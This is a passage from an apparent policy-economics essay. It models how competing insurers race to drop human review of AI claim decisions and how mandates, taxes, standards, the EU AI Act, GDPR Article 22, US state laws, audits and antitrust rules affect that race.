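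A government could require every firm that removes review to carry insurance, so that victims would be compensated even if the firm couldn't pay damages. But this could restart the race to remove review between the new insurer with $10 million and its large rival. If the new insurer had to pay a fair premium of $5 million a year, it would no longer follow its rival in removing review, so the large insurer could hope for a permanent lead. Customers would be compensated for unreviewed errors, but the first removal would come in year 2.6 instead of year 7.3.

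## Standards and review mandates

A law that requires every insurer to keep human review takes away the reward for dropping it first. By contrast, a flat charge or an insurance premium can discourage the follower from removing review, which prolongs the leader's advantage. In the base example, each of the two insurers is worth $85.2 million if they race to remove review and $100 million if the law never lets either of them remove it. An insurer might therefore welcome the requirement even though it would never adopt it alone.

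A voluntary standard is weaker than a mandate because a firm can leave it or secretly break it. In the version of the example where removing review costs nothing up front but the insurer pays for unreviewed errors, an insurer that breaks the standard while its rival keeps review gains $8 million a year before errors. As the AI improves, the cost of those errors falls from $6.1 million in year 8 to $2.7 million in year 12, so the incentive to cheat grows from $1.9 million to $5.3 million a year.

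Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody discovers the breach. To deter the insurer, discovery would then have to cost it more than 19 in year 8 and more than 53 in year 12. If customers always found out within the year, a tenth of those sums would be enough. But even a breach that everyone can see costs the firm nothing if nobody minds it. A hospital might stop buying diagnostic software from a supplier that had lost its certificate, but few people would change insurers over the handling of a $250 food claim.

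### Regulating prices and entry

Regulation can slow a race to adopt a technology even if it doesn't mention the technology. In Riordan's 1992 model, price and entry regulation often slows adoption, to the public's benefit, by making it less attractive to preempt a rival. In some cases it also changes which firm adopts first, so that one adopts sooner than it would have and the other later.

The insurers illustrate both results. Suppose that without a profit cap, insurer A would remove review in year 2.0 and insurer B in year 10.1. A regulator then caps A's yearly profit at 11. A would now earn no more as the only firm without review than after both had removed it, so it stops trying to be first. B no longer has to hurry and removes review in year 6.6, its best date for going first. A follows in year 10.1. If the cap applied to both insurers, neither would gain from going first, and both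 would wait until year 17.0 to remove review.

An actual price rule may work less well. If a regulator makes the first insurer pass on its savings as lower premiums, that insurer keeps less of the savings but may take more customers from its rival. The race slows only if the insurer loses more from passing on the savings than it gains from the extra customers.

Riordan applied the model to American cable and telephone companies, which were considering fiber-optic networks while a rule barred each from the other's market. The case for lifting that rule depended on how much better the telephone companies' technology would be. Similarly, a rule that kept new insurers out of a market might slow the removal of human review, but it might also exclude the insurer with the most accurate software.

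### What each rule changes in the race

In the two-firm race that Hoppe describes, call a firm's yearly profit *S* if it is the sole remover (18), *K* if it keeps review after its rival has dropped it (7), and *B* if both have removed review (11). With *x* and *z* again standing for the present value of a dollar received at the first and second removals, the dates come from

z² = (B − K) / 30

x² + xz + z² = (S − K) / 10

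A large gap between *S* and *K* makes firms hurry to lead. If the gap between *B* and *K* is small, the follower is slow to catch up and the lead lasts longer. The table shows how some possible rules would change these numbers, assuming the firms race whenever they can.

| Rule | What it changes | First removal | Second removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Year 2.0 | Year 10.1 |
| Permanent review mandate | Both firms stay at 10 | Never | Never |
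| Minimum delay of five years | Rules out earlier dates | Year 5.0 | Year 5.0 or 10.1 |
| Performance standard of a third of today's error rate | Rules out dates before the AI is good enough | Year 5.5 | Year 5.5 or 10.1 |
| Public reports of error rates | Lowers *S* to 16 and raises *K* to 8 | Year 3.7 | Year 11.5 |
| Certificate costing 10 | Adds a one-off cost that never falls | Year 2.2 | Year 11.5 |
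| Tax of 3 a year on unreviewed decisions | Lowers *S* to 15 and *B* to 8 | Year 2.4 | Year 17.0 |

A minimum delay can lead firms to remove review all at once on the first permitted day, just as negligence law can if courts accept removal from a known date. If both insurers drop review in year 5, their combined time without it up to year 10.1 is about ten years, compared with eight in the ordinary race. If the harm from errors falls at 20% a year, total harm is still about 12% lower, because the AI is better by then. But a delay that ended before about year 4.6 could leave customers worse off than no delay. The delay eliminates the race only if it lasts until year 10.1, when the follower would want to remove review anyway.

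A performance standard lets a firm remove review once its AI is accurate enough. This gives firms a more useful way to compete, because each can try to reach the required accuracy first. But rare errors are hard to measure. Suppose the standard allows three errors per 1,000 claims and an insurer's AI makes one. An inspector who checks 5,000 claims and accepts up to eight errors would pass this AI about 93% of the time, and an AI exactly at the limit less than 4% of the time. At $3.00 a check, the test costs $15,000. That is 15 cents per claim for an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, but an insurer with 5,000 would have to check a full year's claims.

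Published error rates help only if customers care about them. In the table, some customers leave the insurer that dropped review first and return to the one that kept it. Publication can also backfire. The example's insurers race only if they can see each other's moves, and a report that names the firms without review makes each removal visible. A regulator could instead publish each firm's error rate without disclosing which claims a person checks.

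The certificate does little to delay removal because its price doesn't fall. At a 10% discount rate, paying 10 once is the same as paying 1 a year forever. Like the flat charges discussed under liability, a very expensive certificate could even speed up the first removal by keeping the follower out. A certificate for firms that keep review would instead raise *K* if customers pay more for it.

The right tax on unreviewed decisions is easy to set for an insurer without rivals. In the earlier example of $250 claims, an unreviewed claim causes $2.40 of harm, customers bear $1.40 of it, and a review costs $3.00. At the best share of unreviewed claims, one more review would prevent $3.00 of harm. Customers bear 1.40/2.40 of that, so the tax should be $1.75 per unreviewed claim. This tax cuts the share of claims the insurer leaves unreviewed from 67% to 8%. It can stay the same as the AI improves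 if the cost of a review and the customers' share of the harm don't change. When insurers compete, however, a flat tax leaves most of the race to cut reviews in place, as the table shows.

### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is weaker than its title, "Human Oversight", suggests. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The oversight must also suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Having someone watch a dashboard with a stop button could satisfy much of this, even if that person approves no decisions beforehand.

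The article requires a check before action only for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, where two competent people must separately confirm a match. Lawmakers can waive this requirement in areas such as policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The act's high-risk list includes credit scoring, as well as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not handling a claim for spoiled food.

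Article 14 may still indirectly weaken a race to remove review. A firm whose software already lets people override decisions can restore review more easily, so removing it is less of a commitment.

The oversight rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards that firms needed to show compliance weren't ready.

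Cooley also explains that a model on the EU market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements, and the developer can sell further copies, unless the model's design changes significantly. A similar exemption for firms that have removed review can start a race to remove it. Suppose a mandate takes effect in year 5 but exempts any insurer that has already dropped review. An insurer that still had review at the deadline, when its rival had dropped it, would earn 7 a year forever and be worth 81.8. If both drop review just before the deadline, each is worth 83.8, so both do. Without the mandate, one of them would have kept review until year 10.1.

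The AI Act's exemption is narrower, because it covers a system's design and not a firm's decision to stop checking. It could still encourage developers to release systems early, or to keep selling an old model when a better one would have to meet the new rules.

The standards are coming out slowly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they turn legal requirements into technical specifications and help developers demonstrate compliance. Firms don't have to use them, but those that don't must show compliance another way. Digital Policy Alert reports that a standard on quality management took effect in October 2026. The one on human oversight was still a draft in September, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as general guidance and requirements for every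 sector. Because it covers uses as different as toys and credit scoring, it is unlikely to specify how long a loan officer should spend on an application.

### Credit scores as decisions

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to a review mandate. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. In CJEU (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A firm can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents.

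Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. This typically happens after the decision, so it isn't human review in the sense used here. It also happens only if the person asks, and few customers challenge a refusal, so an insurer that makes 100,000 automated decisions might have to examine only a few hundred.

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the banks made the decisions. But the German court handling the dispute had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, companies could avoid the law by having one company calculate the score and another formally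 make the decision.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, whether Article 22 covers a score depends on who actually determines the outcome. A bank cannot avoid the article just by adding an officer who approves whatever the score indicates. The ruling applies at the same time to every bank that relies heavily on SCHUFA scores, so none can gain an advantage over the others by treating the scores as mere advice. It does not settle how often a lender must depart from a score before it no longer draws strongly on it.

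Article 22 itself may change. The European Commission proposed a reform in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that it would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states seemed to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and that talks on the final law had to wait for the European Parliament to agree on its own. The existing article stays in force until the institutions agree.

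### Doctors and insurers' refusals

American states have passed more specific rules. Khan reports that a 2026 law in Washington State requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, while a 2025 Texas law bans algorithms from denying such benefits at all. Other states require less. Virginia mandates some human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions, and Kentucky makes review of public agencies' automated decisions depend on the risk.

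A rule that requires human review only for refusals can be cheap. If an insurer's AI would refuse one claim in ten, checking only the refusals costs an average of 30 cents per claim, compared with $3.00 for checking every claim, and could still prevent all wrongful refusals. Insurers can still compete on how fast they approve claims, which is mostly good for customers. A physician's time costs more than a claims handler's, but wrongly refusing a treatment also does more damage than wrongly refusing a food claim.

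Insurers could avoid the rule by not calling a decision a refusal. They might ask for more documents until the patient gives up, or approve a shorter hospital stay than the doctor requested. A law that covers every decision to approve less than the doctor requested would prevent much of this.

There is little evidence on whether these laws work. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, and Washington's law is too new to judge. The SCHUFA case is discouraging because it describes banks following a score almost automatically despite the GDPR. The market access rule for stock orders restored prior checks, but software performs them, and a regulator can test software more easily than it can test a tired doctor's reviews.

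Washington could check whether its law reduced wrong refusals by having independent doctors reexamine random samples of refusals from before and after the law, both in Washington and in a state without such a law. If 10% of refusals were wrong and the law reduced this to 6%, about 1,600 refusals from each state in each period would usually be enough to detect the change. Counting appeals would be cheaper, but patients rarely appeal.

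### A signature or a check

The main objection to review mandates is that firms can comply without checking anything. Spatola (2026), writing about government agencies in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls such oversight "procedural theater". Spatola reports experiments in which people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious mistakes. Spatola also cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations of the AI's reasoning reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, such as when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task alone.

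If a mandate required only a signature, competition would also push firms to make reviews cursory instead of removing them. At the 1.2 seconds per claim alleged in the Cigna lawsuit, reviewing 100,000 claims takes 33 hours and costs about $1,250 in wages. At two minutes per claim, it takes 3,333 hours and costs about $125,000. An insurer that signs without reading therefore saves 99% of the wages and can pay claims almost as quickly as one with no review.

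A minimum review time takes away that saving. If every insurer must spend an average of two minutes per claim, none gains by rushing its handlers. An average is better than a minimum for each claim, because a simple claim may need 20 seconds and a suspicious one may need half an hour. But a handler can spend two minutes looking at a claim without thinking about it, so a time rule makes insurers pay for review without ensuring that the review is useful.

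Planted errors measure the value more directly. A regulator could send an insurer 50 claims with known mistakes and require its handlers to catch at least 33. Handlers who catch half of all errors would pass less than once in 50 audits, and those who catch 80% would fail about as rarely. The insurer would pay less than $160 in wages, based on the earlier estimate of $3.13 for five minutes of a handler's time per claim. The regulator would also have to pay for realistic claims and spread them over the year so that nobody can prepare for an audit week.

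Firms could also report how often reviewers override the AI. On its own, this number says little about the quality of review:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the AI gets wrong | 1% | 4% |
| Share of errors that handlers catch | 80% | 20% |
| Reported override rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Claims still wrong after review | 0.2% | 3.2% |

The two insurers report the same override rate, though B lets through 16 times as many errors. An audit with planted errors would reveal the difference. Dividing the override rate by the share of planted errors that reviewers catch also estimates how often each AI is wrong, if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and the overrides are correct. A regulator that set a target for overrides alone would encourage reviewers to change good decisions.

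Some American bills are meant to protect the reviewer's judgment. Khan describes a 2026 California bill that would require an employer's reviewer to gather independent evidence before relying on an algorithm's recommendation about a worker. An early version of another California bill would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept the AI's advice. Other bills weaken review by letting a business use AI without telling people if a person looked at the result, even briefly.

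### Small firms, other jurisdictions and old rules

The wage cost of a mandate grows with the number of decisions, but documentation, certificates and tests cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. Cooley notes that the EU's 2026 changes extend simpler paperwork, which small firms already had, to somewhat larger ones. Simplifying paperwork is safer than exempting firms from review. If the law permanently bound one insurer in the example and exempted the other, the exempt insurer would remove review in year 6.6 and be worth 127.5, while the bound insurer would be worth 84.5. There would be no preemption race, but customers would gradually move to the exempt insurer.

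Firms may also move to places with weaker rules. A mandate is harder to escape if it applies wherever the customer is. The AI Act covers AI whose output people use in the EU, so a bank can't avoid it by running its software elsewhere. An American insurer has to follow the law of the state where it sells a policy. But it can drop review first in states without a mandate, or stop selling in a strict state if review makes its business there unprofitable. A state that fears losing insurers may loosen its rule before its neighbors do.

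A mandate can also outlast its usefulness. If the AI's error rate halves every year, the total harm from one unreviewed claim falls from $2.40 to $0.30 in three years. Allowing for the spread of errors, reviewing nothing would then cost an average of $0.75 per claim, while the mandate would still cost $3.00. An insurer with 100,000 claims would waste $225,000 a year, and customers would wait longer for their money. Reviewers may also add mistakes where the AI has become better than they are.

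An expiry date on a review mandate limits unnecessary review but encourages firms to drop review on the same day, whether or not their AI is ready. A better rule would let each firm stop checking a class of decisions once audits show that the error rate is low enough, and require it to start again if errors rise. Firms would therefore need to keep some trained reviewers.

### When rivals agree to keep review

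Competitors could try to stop the race themselves. If both insurers agreed to keep review until year 17.0, each would be worth 101.2 instead of 85.2. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a mutual promise not to offer cheaper or faster service looks much like a cartel.

American courts have been skeptical of competitors who cite safety to justify agreements that limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from discussing fees before a client chose an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. In 1986 it ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, supposedly to protect patients from bad claims decisions.

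American insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law, but it probably wouldn't protect an agreement among them to keep human review. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover an insurer's use of a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and charges were reasonable. Congress largely removed the exemption for health insurers in 2021.

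European law may permit more agreements between competitors. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save money on electricity. Insurers could make a similar case for agreeing to keep human review if they could show that customers lose more from unreviewed errors than they gain from lower premiums and quicker payment.

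Regulators have good reason to ask for that evidence. The date of 17.0 maximizes the two insurers' profits, and the calculation leaves out their customers. A cartel could keep a useless check for years to avoid competing on speed, then defend it as a safety measure. Each insurer can lawfully decide on its own to keep human review and advertise that it does. American insurers can also lobby together for a mandate, because antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to lawmakers.
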